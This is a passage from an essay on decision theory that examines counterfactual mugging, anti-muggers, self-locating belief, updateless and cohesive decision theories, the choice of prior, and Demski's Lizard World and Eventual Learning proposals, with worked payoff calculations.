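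The copy doesn't have to care much about the original, either. A copy that cared only about itself would have no reason to pay, since someone else gets the prize. But suppose Omega certainly runs a copy, and the copy values a dollar for the original at a fraction *w* of a dollar for itself. By the same calculation, paying is better when *w* is above 1%. Both thresholds are low because Omega's prize is a hundred times as large as its demand.

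With an anti-mugger, it matters much more who runs copies. Suppose Omega runs them and the anti-mugger predicts you some other way. Nobody in the anti-mugger's world hears Omega's speech, so hearing it rules that world out. You are then equally likely to be the real agent after tails or Omega's copy after heads, and paying is worth $4,950. You pay, although the best plan under your original prior was to refuse. If only the anti-mugger runs copies, you are the real agent after tails with probability 1/3 and the anti-mugger's copy with probability 2/3, so you refuse. An agent that pays when only Omega runs copies makes the same choice as a selective updater, but it has a reason to treat the two facts differently, because its evidence excludes the anti-mugger and leaves heads possible.

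So the simulation argument recovers the best plan only when the positions you might occupy match the places where your policy has an effect. Cooper and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in a prisoner's dilemma between twins wearing different-coloured shoes. The twins' choices are correlated, but each can tell from her shoes which twin she is, and a causal decision theorist who knows that will defect.

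### How should you count copies?

Equal weights look natural when there is one copy for each prediction. If a predictor runs several copies, you need a rule for *self-locating belief*, which is belief about which person you are or what moment it is. The standard test case is Sleeping Beauty. She wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and on waking she can't remember whether she has woken before. *Thirders* say that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because a third of her expected awakenings follow heads. *Halfers* say 1/2, because she was certain to wake at least once and has learned nothing about the coin.

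The general form of thirding, also called the self-indication assumption, makes your probability of being in a position proportional to the expected number of agents in that position. The halfer's rule eliminates worlds in which nobody observes what you observe and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. It then divides each remaining world's probability equally among the agents in it who share your evidence.

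To see the difference, suppose that one of the two predictors runs three copies instead of one, and each copy's answer decides a third of that predictor's prize. The original prior still favours refusing by $2,525. The table shows how much better paying looks to a full updater under each combination of decision theory and rule:

| Decision theory and rule | One copy each | Omega runs three | Anti-mugger runs three |
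|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, thirding | −$2,525 | −$1,683 | −$1,263 |
| Causal, halfing | −$2,525 | −$4,192 | +$808 |
| Evidential, thirding | −$2,525 | +$1,650 | −$6,263 |
| Evidential, halfing | −$2,525 | −$2,525 | −$2,525 |

Suppose Omega runs three copies of the agent. A thirder assigns probability 1/2 to being one of them, 1/6 to being the real agent and 1/3 to being the anti-mugger's copy. An evidential decision theorist with these beliefs expects the three copies to answer alike, so it values paying at 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/6 × $100 = $4,983 and refusing at $3,333, and it pays. It counts the copies twice, once in its beliefs and again when it credits itself with their combined effect. A causal decision theorist with the same beliefs credits itself with only a third of Omega's prize, so it refuses.

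An agent that combines halfing with causal decision theory makes the opposite mistake. If the anti-mugger runs three copies, the agent still gives the anti-mugger's world a probability of one half, but expects refusing to earn only a third of the prize. It therefore underestimates the gain from refusing by a factor of three, and pays.

The reference class, the set of observers among whom you count yourself, can matter too. Some people who reject thirding ask what fraction of all the observations in a world match yours. Suppose that the original makes one observation in every world, and a copy makes one more wherever a predictor runs it. In Omega's game without an anti-mugger, the speech makes up half the observations in the heads world and all of them in the tails world. You would then put the chance of heads at 1/3 and still pay Omega, for an expected gain of about $3,267. If the prize were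 only $150, the best plan would still be to pay, for an expected gain of $25, but under this rule you would refuse, because you would expect to lose about $17.

### Why thirding suits causal decision theory

Each causal thirding entry in the last two columns is the original −$2,525 divided by the expected number of agents who hear the speech. That expected number is 1.5 when Omega runs three copies and 2 when the anti-mugger does.

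In general, making your policy slightly more likely to pay changes the plan's prior value by a sum over positions, where each term is the expected number of agents in that position times the effect of one agent there paying instead of refusing. A thirder's probabilities are those same expected numbers, scaled to add up to one. So when a thirder who follows causal decision theory calculates the expected gain from paying, the result is the rate at which the plan's prior value changes, up to a constant factor. If the plan is already the best one, no small change can improve it, so the agent has no reason to depart from it.

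Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a result of this kind in 1997 for problems where other parts of the world depend on the agent only through exact copies of the agent. Cooper and colleagues extend it, and call a policy *ratifiable* if a causal decision theorist who expects to follow it everywhere has no reason to act differently now. In Piccione and Rubinstein's setting, the policy that is best from the prior is always ratifiable for a thirder.

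But the best plan need not be the only ratifiable policy. Suppose Omega runs two copies of you on heads and awards the prize only if both pay. Without an anti-mugger, the best plan is still to pay, for $4,950. If you expect to pay, paying now is better, because the other copy will pay too. If you expect to refuse, the other copy will also refuse, so paying can't win the prize and might cost you $100. Refusing is therefore ratifiable too. Paying with a probability of 0.5% is also ratifiable if each copy randomises separately, because at that probability you are indifferent between paying and refusing. Yet this policy loses 12.5 cents on average, the worst result of any policy. In one of Cooper and colleagues' own examples, three policies are ratifiable, and one of them is the worst available.

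A causal thirder can carry out the best plan if it expects to, but it may instead be stuck with a bad plan that no single copy has any reason to abandon. An agent that chooses the best policy outright doesn't have this problem.

### Doing without simulations

A predictor might not run copies, or might respond to your policy in a complicated way. Cooper and colleagues represent each part of the world that depends on your policy, including you, as a *dependant*. A dependence function gives the probabilities of the dependant's actions for each policy you could have.

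They first consider dependants that behave as though they had run a fixed number of copies of you and applied some rule to the copies' choices. A dependant can be modelled this way exactly when its dependence function is a polynomial in your choice probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients. The best prior policy is then ratifiable for a thirder who treats the imagined copies as real. If the function is only continuous, models with more and more copies can approximate it, and the best plans for these approximations approach the best plans for the original problem.

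Their last approach needs no simulations, imagined or real. They call it Generalised Generalised Thirding, and it works whenever the dependence functions are differentiable, so that small changes in your policy have well-defined effects. Let *F*(π) be the dependant's policy when yours is π. For each dependant, they find a weight ρ and a transformation τ such that

*F*(π + ε(π′ − π)) ≈ *F*(π) + ερ(τ(π′) − *F*(π))

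for small ε. As your policy moves a little way from π towards π′, the dependant's policy moves towards τ(π′) at ρ times the rate. You then give each position a probability proportional to ρ multiplied by the expected number of times it occurs. If you are at a dependant's position, you treat your choosing an act as making the dependant follow τ of that act.

For example, suppose Omega predicts you correctly 75% of the time without running a copy. If you would pay with probability *p*, Omega predicts payment with probability 0.25 + 0.5*p*. We can set ρ to 1 and let τ be a 75% chance of predicting payment if you pay and a 25% chance if you refuse. You then assign a probability of one half to being the real agent after tails and one half to being in the position of Omega's prediction after heads. Paying is better by 0.5 × 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $2,450, the same advantage it had before the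 toss.

Cooper and colleagues prove that the best prior policy is always ratifiable under these beliefs, and in an appendix they extend the result to agents who might make several observations. By "best" they mean best by evidential standards, so a prediction Omega made before you were born still counts as depending on your policy. The theorem also covers the anti-mugger, whether or not it runs copies. If the anti-mugger has a probability of 0.5, refusing is the best plan, and an agent with these beliefs can follow it.

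In some problems where a dependence function jumps, no reasonable set of self-locating beliefs makes the best plan ratifiable. Here "reasonable" means that you give some probability to being any exact copy of yourself that might exist, regard your act as making that copy's act more likely, and give no probability to being in a situation that has no chance of occurring. The theorem also assumes that, given their policies, dependants randomise independently each time they act, and the paper shows that this assumption is needed.

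It is also hard to say what you believe when you think you might be a prediction. Cooper and colleagues suggest that whether you identify with something should perhaps depend only on how it behaves or functions. If Omega's prediction is bound to match what you do, you might treat it as a copy of yourself, even if it is only a few lines of calculation. They also require that your beliefs not depend on your values, so you can't adjust your beliefs to get the answer you want.

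Yet the weights aren't unique. In the 75% example, we could set ρ at 2 and make τ respond half as strongly. You would then give probability 2/3 instead of 1/2 to being in the prediction's position, though your evidence and the ratifiable policies would be the same. Since the same evidence allows either probability, the belief looks more like a way of doing the planner's calculation than an opinion about where you are.

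### Should beliefs be chosen to suit the plan?

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) rejects the idea that good plans are the test of good beliefs. It defends evidential decision theorists who are thirders, the combination that led to counting Omega's three copies twice. Critics object that such an agent will accept bets that are sure to lose money.

In an example adapted from Rachael Briggs, Sleeping Beauty can make a bet on Sunday that wins $17 if the coin lands heads and loses $14 if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, she can make a second bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 on average. When she wakes, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 and expects to accept the second bet twice if the coin landed tails, so she values accepting at 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19, or about $1.67. If she takes every bet, she loses $2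 whichever way the coin lands.

DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty can commit on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet, so nobody can exploit her, and that if she couldn't commit, the second bet is a good one by the beliefs she has when she wakes. DiGiovanni compares this to the view that you should commit to paying in counterfactual mugging if you get the chance, but shouldn't pay if you are "born into" the problem. On this view, the world where the coin landed the other way doesn't exist, and an agent that is no longer choosing in advance has no reason to decide as if it were still choosing in advance.

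This reply doesn't show that an evidential thirder follows the best plan, and DiGiovanni denies that the agent has to. If Omega runs one copy of the agent and there is no anti-mugger, the agent pays because it might be the copy. If Omega runs three copies and there is an anti-mugger, the agent pays even though its original plan was to refuse. DiGiovanni's argument gives it no reason to regret this unless it could have committed itself earlier.

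DiGiovanni's other argument applies more directly to anyone who picks a rule because it leads to the right bets. Thirding leads causal decision theorists to the best plan, and halfing does the same for evidential decision theorists, at least when all the copies share the same evidence, act alike and care about the same money. Someone unsure which decision theory is correct would then have to be unsure, for that reason alone, how likely they are to be a copy. DiGiovanni finds this "bizarrely ad hoc" and thinks beliefs should follow principles about evidence.

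Halfing doesn't always lead evidential decision theorists to follow the best plan either. DiGiovanni adapts a case from Joe Carlsmith in which ten people close their eyes and God tosses a coin. On heads, one person chosen at random gets a red jacket, and on tails they all do. Suppose everyone in a red jacket can take a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Before the toss, a plan to accept costs each person 25 cents on average. But a halfer who finds they have a red jacket still gives heads a probability of 1/2. If they care only about their own money, they accept because they expect to gain $2. A thirder gives heads a probability of 1/11 and refuses, in line with the best plan.

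This is a good objection to choosing self-locating beliefs by their results, but it doesn't show that paying Omega is a mistake. Carlsmith, whom DiGiovanni quotes, is surprised that people writing about these puzzles adjust their beliefs to bet a certain way instead of just betting that way. Someone who wants the benefits of the best plan can likewise follow it directly. As DiGiovanni notes, an evidential decision theorist who chooses by the best policy under a prior will make the same choices whichever of these rules they accept.

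## What does an agent that plans from its prior do, and which prior should it use?

An agent can also treat Omega's presence and the coin alike by choosing a policy without conditioning on either. It finds the policy that ranks best under its original prior, then does what that policy prescribes for the speech it has just heard. If that prior contains only Omega's game, the agent pays. If it also contains anti-muggers, whether the agent pays depends on how much weight they have, so anyone who recommends this rule must also say which prior to use.

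### Two versions of the rule

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) sets out the best-known version. *Timeline of decision theory* dates it to 13 August, about five months after Nesov's post, and notes that it doesn't yet use the name "updateless decision theory". Dai asks you to imagine being a program, S. You receive an input X, which contains all your memories and sensory data, and return an output Y. You care about a list of other programs, each describing a way the whole universe might be, some of which run S as a part. For each possible Y, you work out how these programs would run if S returned Y on input X. You then return the output with the highest expected utility.

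Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a program of this kind, with the sides of the coin swapped so that Omega asks for money on heads. On heads, the program runs S on the request and subtracts $100 if S pays. On tails, it runs Omega's prediction of how S would answer the same request and adds $10,000 if Omega predicts that S would pay. Each side has a weight of one half, and S's answer affects the payoff on both, so S pays.

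This version chooses an output for one input at a time. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes an algorithm that settles its outputs for all inputs together. Before it receives anything, it calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs:

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) · U(*E*)

Here *E* is a complete history of how the programs run, U(*E*) is its utility, and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent implements *f*. When an input arrives, the algorithm returns the output that the best mapping assigns to it. The change matters if, for example, you win a prize only when your answers to "heads" and "tails" would differ, because an agent that picks one answer at a time has to guess the other. Nesov's problem contains only one request, so both versions pay.

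Meacham arrived at a similar rule while looking for one that recommends what you would have wanted to bind yourself to do. He calls it *cohesive* decision theory, and it ranks strategies by

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(*w* : CS) · iu(*w*)

Here ic and iu are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. CS is the proposition that the agent follows a particular comprehensive strategy, which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. Meacham counts the agent's current beliefs as part of a decision problem, so an agent who learns that the coin landed tails faces a different problem, for which the strategy may prescribe a different act.

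The two theories differ over what a strategy can influence. Meacham lets readers interpret the colon causally or evidentially, as in his formula for single acts. Dai counts the logical consequences of S's output, including its effects on any program that must give the same answer as S. Soares and Fallenstein show that this difference can change the decision. In their example, a researcher has a copy of an AI system's original source code and can release a virus that will cost them both $150 million unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only when confident that the system will pay. A system that chooses the best policy by its causal effects pays, because nothing it does now can affect a copy made earlier. A system refuses if it treats the copy's answer as its own, so the researcher doesn't release the virus.

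The causal version of Meacham's theory has the same trouble with Omega. Let *t* be the initial probability that your strategy takes effect early enough to influence Omega's prediction. In expectation, paying gains $5,000*t* from heads and loses $50 from tails, so it is the better strategy only if *t* is above 1%. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, raises this problem for Newcomb's predictor. An agent without any of its evidence would have to assign a probability to living before the prediction, and Greene finds such probabilities "vague or impossible to specify". The evidential and logical versions don't need them, so the rest of this section assumes one of those versions.

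### Why act on probabilities you no longer hold?

One objection to the cohesive rule is that you should do what seems reasonable by your current beliefs, not your initial ones. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means what standard decision theory recommends, the objector is assuming what is in dispute. He thinks we should accept the rule to the extent that its recommendations are intuitively correct. That gives the rule only weak support in counterfactual mugging, where people's intuitions conflict.

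Greene has a more systematic argument. He compares a decision theorist to a scientist testing a drug, who changes one thing and measures the effect on another. If you vary the act in Newcomb's problem and hold the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. Varying the agent's decision theory changes the prediction too, and agents whose theories recommend taking one box earn far more. Greene thinks the second experiment shows which agents are rational. He finds it odd to say that rational people do worse than others with equal goals, abilities, beliefs and luck.

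In Omega's game, refusing comes out $100 ahead in the first experiment, and paying comes out $4,950 ahead on average in the second. Schwarz and the defenders of functional decision theory disagreed over these two ways of counting. Greene adds conditions for a fair test. One is that nobody may reward or punish agents for the theory they follow, as opposed to what they would do. This condition doesn't exclude the anti-mugger, which pays anyone who would refuse Omega, whatever their reasons.

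The test also requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate, so it uses chances that match the agent's probabilities. We therefore can't use the test to choose a prior. Under the prior of the 2020 example, refusers do better by $2,525, while under the intermediate prior, payers do better by $4,950. Greene's argument is a reason to compare whole policies, but each side can make that comparison with its own probabilities.

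### When does the planner pay?

Worlds where the agent's answer to Omega makes no difference add the same amount to both policies, so we can ignore them. Let *q* be the anti-mugger's share of the remaining weight and 1 − *q* the share of Omega's game. As with Caspian's magic box, paying is worth $4,950(1 − *q*) and refusing is worth $10,000*q*, so the agent pays when *q* is below about 0.331. In the 2020 example *q* is 0.5, so the agent refuses.

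More generally, if Omega demands *d* dollars and offers a prize of *A*, and the anti-mugger offers *B*, the agent pays when *q* is below (*A* − *d*) / (*A* − *d* + 2*B*). With Nesov's figures for Omega, the threshold depends on the anti-mugger's prize as follows:

| Anti-mugger's prize | Agent pays if the anti-mugger's share is below |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 83.2% |
| $10,000 | 33.1% |
| $100,000 | 4.7% |
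| $1,000,000 | 0.5% |

Short explanations of UDT usually omit this calculation. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) says that the agent pays because its decision affects both the heads and tails universes, which have equal weight "by assumption". This argument supports only the narrow claim about an agent whose prior contains nothing but Omega's game.

### Are anti-muggers too complicated to matter?

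One reason to think that *q* is small, raised in the discussion of the 2020 example, is that an anti-mugger is more complicated than Omega, because a full description of it has to include Omega's request. A common way to build a prior is to favour simple hypotheses. Solomonoff's prior, the best-known example, gives a hypothesis a weight of roughly 2⁻ⁿ if it takes *n* bits to write as a computer program, so each extra bit halves the weight.

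A small difference in description length is enough to make paying better. If the anti-mugger takes *k* more bits to describe than Omega's game, paying is better when 4,950 > 10,000 × 2⁻ᵏ, which holds when *k* is above about 1.01. At exactly one bit, the anti-mugger has the same weight as the heads half of Omega's game, so the two $10,000 prizes cancel out, and the $100 that Omega collects on tails makes refusing slightly better. With ten extra bits, the anti-mugger has less than a thousandth of the weight of Omega's game, and paying is far better.

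But a larger prize can make up for the extra bits, since each doubling of the prize offsets one of them. An anti-mugger with ten extra bits would have to offer about $5.07 million to outweigh Omega. Enormous numbers can also have short descriptions. Raising the prize from $10,000 to 10¹⁰⁰ dollars adds only a few symbols to the description, yet it offsets about 319 bits. If utility keeps rising in proportion to money, a preference for simplicity therefore can't rule out every anti-mugger. It could if there were a limit to how much any prize was worth to you.

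The number of extra bits the anti-mugger needs is also hard to estimate. Its program looks shorter than Omega's because it needs no coin and never collects money. It only has to predict the answer of S (in Dai's notation) and pay out. But it also has to specify the input S is responding to, which includes Omega's entire speech and everything else you would remember at the time. Omega's program doesn't need to specify this input, because the history of Omega's world produces it. This probably makes the anti-mugger more complicated overall, but the size of the difference depends on the details of both stories.

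A hypothesis that is short in one programming language may be longer in another, so its prior probability also depends on the language. For an agent that updates, a difference of a few bits seldom matters for long, because evidence soon outweighs it. An agent that plans from its prior never reweights its hypotheses, so here a difference of two bits could permanently determine whether it pays.

### Do opposite predictors cancel out?

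Another reply is that for every predictor who rewards refusing, there is an equally likely one who rewards paying. Their prizes would cancel, so the agent's choice would depend only on Omega's game.

Taken strictly, this argument supports refusing to pay. When the coin lands heads, Omega is itself a predictor who rewards people for being willing to pay. If every such predictor has an opposite of equal weight, then Omega on heads is matched by an anti-mugger with half the weight of Omega's whole game. The two prizes cancel, leaving only the $100 you lose on tails. A defender of paying therefore has to find a reason in the original prior why the other predictors cancel but Omega does not.

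The other predictors would also have to cancel very closely. Suppose that those who reward paying and those who reward refusing each offer a prize of $10,000, and together have 100 times the weight of Omega's game. If those who reward refusing have more than about 50.25% of that combined weight, the agent refuses. You could pair each predictor with its opposite by swapping "would pay" and "would refuse" in its rule, which should leave the length of the description roughly the same. But roughly equal lengths aren't enough, because a difference of one bit changes a predictor's weight by a factor of two.

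If you have no reason to expect more predictors of one kind than the other, you might still estimate that the difference in their numbers is zero on average. This is a sensible way to choose a prior when you have nothing better to go on, and it would lead you to pay. But a prior chosen another way, such as by the lengths of programs, might not have the same balance.

### What changes when Omega appears?

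Seeing Omega doesn't raise the weight this agent gives to Omega's world, because it ranks policies by the weights it had before it saw anything. Dai explains that when S receives input X, it may instead find that some of the programs it cares about never run S on X and don't otherwise depend on S's answer to X. It can ignore those programs while it chooses an answer.

Planning from a prior often has the same effect as learning, as the button example showed. In Dai's second example, S is scored on how well it forecasts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that starts with five red balls and five white ones. Under the best mapping, the probability S gives to red equals the share of red balls left in the urn, which is 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An agent that conditioned on each draw would make the same forecasts.

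When Omega appears, S can ignore the programs in which nobody asks how it would respond to Omega, but it still has to consider the anti-mugger's program, because the payoff there depends on S's answer to the input it has just received.

Evidence about predictors can still affect what the agent does, since its policy can give different answers after different evidence. Suppose two kinds of universe are equally likely. In the first, you have a 90% chance of facing Omega's game and a 10% chance of facing an anti-mugger, and in the second these chances are reversed. You can learn which kind you live in from reliable records. If each anti-mugger asks what you would do after reading the records of its own universe, the best policy is to pay in the first kind, where paying is worth $4,455 and refusing $1,000, and to refuse in the second, where paying is worth $495 and refusing $9,000. An agent that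 follows this policy seems to have learned from the records.

Now suppose that every anti-mugger, in either kind of universe, asks what you would do after reading the records of the first kind. Being willing to pay after reading those records adds 0.5 × $4,455 = $2,227.50 to your policy's value. Being willing to refuse adds 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $9,000 = $5,000, so you should refuse even if the records show that nearly everyone around you meets Omega. The records are as reliable as before, but your response to them now also affects what you get from anti-muggers in the other kind of universe.

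### Lizard World

Demski thinks this dependence on the prior is a serious problem for UDT. In his example, Lizard World rewards you if your policy agrees with full updating, so a world you know you don't live in can control what you do. He argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that an agent needs a broad prior to learn, because it can't come to believe anything it gave no probability. But a broad prior contains many strange worlds, and an agent that never reweights them may obey what Demski calls "random imperatives from imaginary Lizards".

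The lizards don't have to offer much. The earlier figure of $4,950 for the reward that would make you refuse assumed that you were certain to face Omega's game on Earth. If your chance of meeting Omega there is only one in a million, a reward of one cent is enough. (Since the lizards look at your whole policy, their reward also has to outweigh whatever you would give up by updating fully in every other situation.)

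Demski points out that the lizards' offer is itself a counterfactual mugging. If you refuse Omega for their sake, you give up an advantage on Earth in return for a reward in a world you know isn't real. A full updater also refuses Omega, but never to please the lizards. So someone who defends paying Omega by arguing that unreal branches matter can't dismiss Lizard World merely because it is unreal.

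Even without rival worlds, an agent that plans from its prior may keep paying indefinitely because of a single coin toss. Demski imagines that Omega returns every week, forever, and asks for another $100 on the basis of the same toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 for every week in which you would have paid on tails. The calculation never changes, so the agent pays each time. After 100 weeks it has handed over $10,000, though it has known the result since the first day. Demski suspects that many readers who would pay once will begin to have doubts. Those doubts may also apply to the first payment, because a single demand for the whole sum would raise the same question.

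A defender can reply that any Bayesian with a strange enough prior will behave strangely, like the one who gives up apples to please a god. To see why Demski finds Lizard World harder to deal with, suppose that the god, if it exists, has a one-half chance of sending a visible sign each year, and that no signs appear otherwise. After 20 years without a sign, the odds in favour of the god have fallen by a factor of about a million, so a full updater can eat apples with little worry. An agent that plans from its prior can too, because the god rewards only what the agent does in the world where the god exists, and 20 years without a sign are very unlikely there.

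Suppose instead that the lizards send such signs in Lizard World, but base their reward on what you would do on Earth after 20 years without one. The absence of signs reassures a full updater as before. It doesn't reassure an agent that plans from its prior, because the lizards' reward doesn't depend on how often people in Lizard World go 20 years without a sign. So a bad prior can hurt both kinds of agent, but evidence corrects some mistakes for the full updater that it can't correct for the planner.

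In a dialogue Demski imagines, an opponent argues that UDT departs from what looks best on Earth only when it has a good reason, and that refusing Omega would be the right policy if Lizard World really had a probability of one half. Demski agrees that this follows if you trust the prior, but objects that "'prior reason' is not the same as 'good reason'". The opponent is right that the agent makes no mistake judged by the prior, but this is little reassurance to someone who now thinks the prior gave Lizard World far too much weight.

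The opponent also argues that an agent that updates will want to rewrite itself to stop updating. In 2024 Demski replied that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT would leave itself unchanged either, and that an agent with a broad prior would probably rewrite itself out of ignorance. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results on when agents preserve their own properties, including agents that follow various versions of UDT. Such results can help show when an agent would keep its rule, but an agent that keeps its rule could still have a bad prior.

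### How far back should the prior reach?

A rule for following an earlier plan has to specify which earlier time counts. Greene compares three such rules. Under David Gauthier's, you carry out a plan if following it maximised expected utility at some earlier time, but the rule doesn't specify which time. Under Edward McClennen's, you evaluate a plan from the moment you actually resolved to follow it. Nesov's agent never had a chance to resolve to pay, so it refuses under McClennen's rule. Meacham's rule requires initial probabilities rather than an earlier resolution, and he considers several candidates for those probabilities.

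The most literal choice is the first set of probabilities you ever had. Meacham finds this uncomfortable, because there seems to be no reason to prefer your first opinions to your last. A person's first opinions would be those of an infant, who has no opinions about Omega. A computer program might instead use the beliefs of whoever wrote it. In the thread under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, one participant proposed that a program should do what its creator would have wanted, as though the creator had written down the best output for every possible input. If Omega had already tossed the coin without the creator knowing, the program should still pay after learning that it lost.

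Another participant asked what should happen if the creator had its own creator with different beliefs, and thought the program should perhaps use the earlier creator's beliefs. A program that rewrites itself also creates its later versions, so the same theory should cover its creators and its past selves. The proposal gives no obvious place to stop going back. Each step back also removes knowledge, so the earliest creator might have had the least idea of how many anti-muggers there are.

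You could instead plan from your present beliefs. If "present" means after Omega has finished speaking, this is the same as full updating, and you refuse to pay. "Present" therefore has to mean an earlier time, such as the day you adopted the rule. Your prior would then include what you had learned about the world by that day, which could rule out many of the lizards.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a related result, in which causal decision theorists who can rewrite themselves would choose to judge all their later acts from the moment of rewriting. This would help them in games that begin afterwards but not in games that began earlier. In Omega's game, a fixed starting date can also have the odd consequence that two people with the same evidence and beliefs act differently. Suppose both read the same convincing proof that anti-muggers don't exist, but one adopted the rule the day before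 reading it and the other the day after. The first might refuse Omega because of anti-muggers that both know don't exist.

Meacham also gives a formula that averages a strategy's value over the initial priors you might have had, weighted by how likely you now think each one is and using your current utilities. Suppose you think it equally likely that your initial prior gave the anti-mugger a probability of 0.5 or 0.1, and Omega's game the rest. Paying is worth $2,475 under the first prior and $4,455 under the second, an average of $3,465. Refusing averages $3,000, so you pay. If you then found an old diary showing that the probability was 0.5, you would refuse. Meeting Omega shouldn't have a similar effect, because you learn from it which predictor exists, not how likely you once thought each predictor was.

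Meacham prefers the *ur-prior*, the probabilities you ought to have if you had no evidence. He also mentions a variant that uses the initial probabilities of an ideal person in your situation. Neither depends on your date of birth or on when you adopted the rule. Some philosophers think only one ur-prior is correct, while others allow different agents to have different ones. If different ur-priors are allowed, two people could reason perfectly from the same evidence and still disagree about paying Omega because *q* is 0.3 in one person's ur-prior and 0.4 in the other's.

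An ideal prior could also include too much knowledge. Demski describes a version of the problem in which Omega uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin. An ideal reasoner who knew all of mathematics from the start would give the actual digit a probability of 1, so it would never pay. Someone who thinks you should pay in this version has to choose a prior that leaves some mathematics uncertain. Demski's imagined opponent wants a prior broad enough that the agent makes the trades we would endorse, but not so broad that it makes sacrifices for worlds we don't believe in, and suggests using "exactly our own prior". Demski answers that we don't know what our own prior is, and takes this as a reason to let an agent keep learning which prior is correct.

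He also notes that we can't choose between priors by accuracy alone. In Nesov's story, the most accurate prior would have assigned probability 1 to both Omega's arrival and tails, and an agent that planned from it would keep its $100. To recommend paying, we need a standard that prefers a prior with less information about the coin. If the standard also allows the prior to include the fact that Omega is coming, it selects the intermediate prior again.

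## Can there be a good reason to update on some facts and not others?

An agent can update on some facts and not others. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless decision-making, points out that infinitely many rules lie between updating on everything and updating on nothing, and that they form a lattice rather than a line. With just two facts, Omega's presence and the coin's result, an agent could update on neither, on both, only on Omega's presence, or only on the result. Updating on both goes further than updating on one, but neither of the two single-fact options goes further than the other. So we have to specify which facts an agent should update on, as well as how much it should update.

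Soto sees a trade-off in using any piece of information. Suppose you could find out whether the trillionth digit of π is odd. Knowing this would help you if a quiz host asked about it. But if Omega might use that digit in place of its coin, you expect, by your present beliefs, to do better if your answer to Omega doesn't depend on the digit.

Soto explains why learning everything first and deciding afterwards which facts to use doesn't avoid the trade-off. If your decision depends on what you have learned, the information has already affected your plan. For example, an agent that knows the coin landed tails can see that using this fact will save it $100. If your decision doesn't depend on what you have learned, you are following a rule you could have adopted beforehand.

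Soto doubts that any simple rule separates the facts an agent should update on from the rest. People have proposed several such rules, usually to solve other problems. A rule helps the selective updater only if it separates Omega's presence from the coin's result, and only if there is some reason to adopt it besides wanting to pay.

### The date of the commitment

You could update only on facts you learned before committing yourself to a plan. Causal decision theorists who can rewrite themselves would do this, and Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the resulting agent.

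Suppose Omega explains its game on Monday, tosses the coin on Wednesday and tells you the result at once.

| When you commit | What you know by then | What your plan says |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Neither fact | Whatever is best under the original prior |
| Tuesday | Omega's presence | Pay |
| Thursday | Omega's presence and tails | Refuse |

Someone who commits on Tuesday has a good reason to treat the two facts differently, because they made a plan when they knew about Omega but not about the result. In Nesov's story, you hear about Omega and the result of the coin toss in the same speech, so there is no date when you knew one but not the other.

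Planning from an earlier date can even make you update on the wrong fact. In 2010, a LessWrong contributor discussed a case in which the toss took place a million years before Omega asks you to pay, and heads would have led Omega to make the sky green. Anyone who has seen a blue sky has had evidence of the result since childhood, long before hearing of Omega. If you had decided last year whether to commit to paying, your probabilities would have taken account of tails but not Omega's presence, and you would have refused. The contributor concluded that nobody had ever had a reason to commit to paying, but later changed their mind.

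### Old news and fresh news

In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski describes a way to decide by age which observations an agent updates on. Let B(*n*) be the beliefs the agent would have if it updated on everything it had observed up to time *n*. Under *Eventual Learning*, the agent at time *t* follows the policy that is best under B(*f*(*t*)), where *f*(*t*) grows without limit. Setting *f*(*t*) equal to *t* gives full updating, so Demski has a slower rate in mind. The agent then plans from beliefs that lag behind its evidence but eventually take every observation into account.

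Eventual Learning changes what happens when Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same toss. To keep the total finite, suppose you value a dollar next week at 99 cents today. Before the toss, a plan to pay in week *n*, counting from zero, is worth

0.99ⁿ × (0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100) = 0.99ⁿ × $4,950

This is positive for every week, whatever you do in the others, so the best policy is to pay every time. That policy is worth $4,950 / 0.01 = $495,000. An agent that plans from a prior containing only this game therefore never stops paying.

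An Eventual Learner with the same prior and a lag of 52 weeks also pays at first. For the first 52 payments, it plans from beliefs that predate Omega's announcement, in which heads has a probability of one half. After that, the beliefs it plans from include the announcement, and the probability of heads drops to zero. Every further payment would only lose $100, so the agent stops after paying $5,200.

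This doesn't give the selective updater what it needs, because the agent learns of Omega's presence and the coin's result at the same time. Its planning beliefs exclude both facts for 52 weeks and then include both, so it never plans from the intermediate prior.

It is different if Omega tosses a new coin every week. Demski wants an agent in this position to learn to pay, and a lag can have that effect even if the agent starts with the 2020 prior, which gives the anti-mugger a probability of one half. (Assume that the anti-mugger, if it exists, also makes its offer every week.)

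| Situation | First 52 weeks | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One toss, prior contains only Omega's game | Pays | Refuses |
| One toss, 2020 prior | Refuses | Refuses |
| New toss every week, 2020 prior | Refuses | Pays |

In the last row, the agent's planning beliefs eventually include its early meetings with Omega, which rule out the anti-mugger, but not this week's toss. It updates on Omega's presence and not on the coin because only the coin's result is recent.

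Demski wants the planning beliefs to catch up so that the agent doesn't follow a bad prior forever, as it might for the sake of Lizard World. This is a reason to update on every fact eventually, but it doesn't settle how long to wait, and it doesn't help someone who meets Omega only once. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that UDT can fail to learn, but he doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

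Demski also considers keeping UDT but restricting the prior so that one branch can't keep depending on another without limit. An imagined opponent objects that the agent would then be deluded unless the world has such a limit, and he concedes that the world allows both Lizard World and the weekly mugging.

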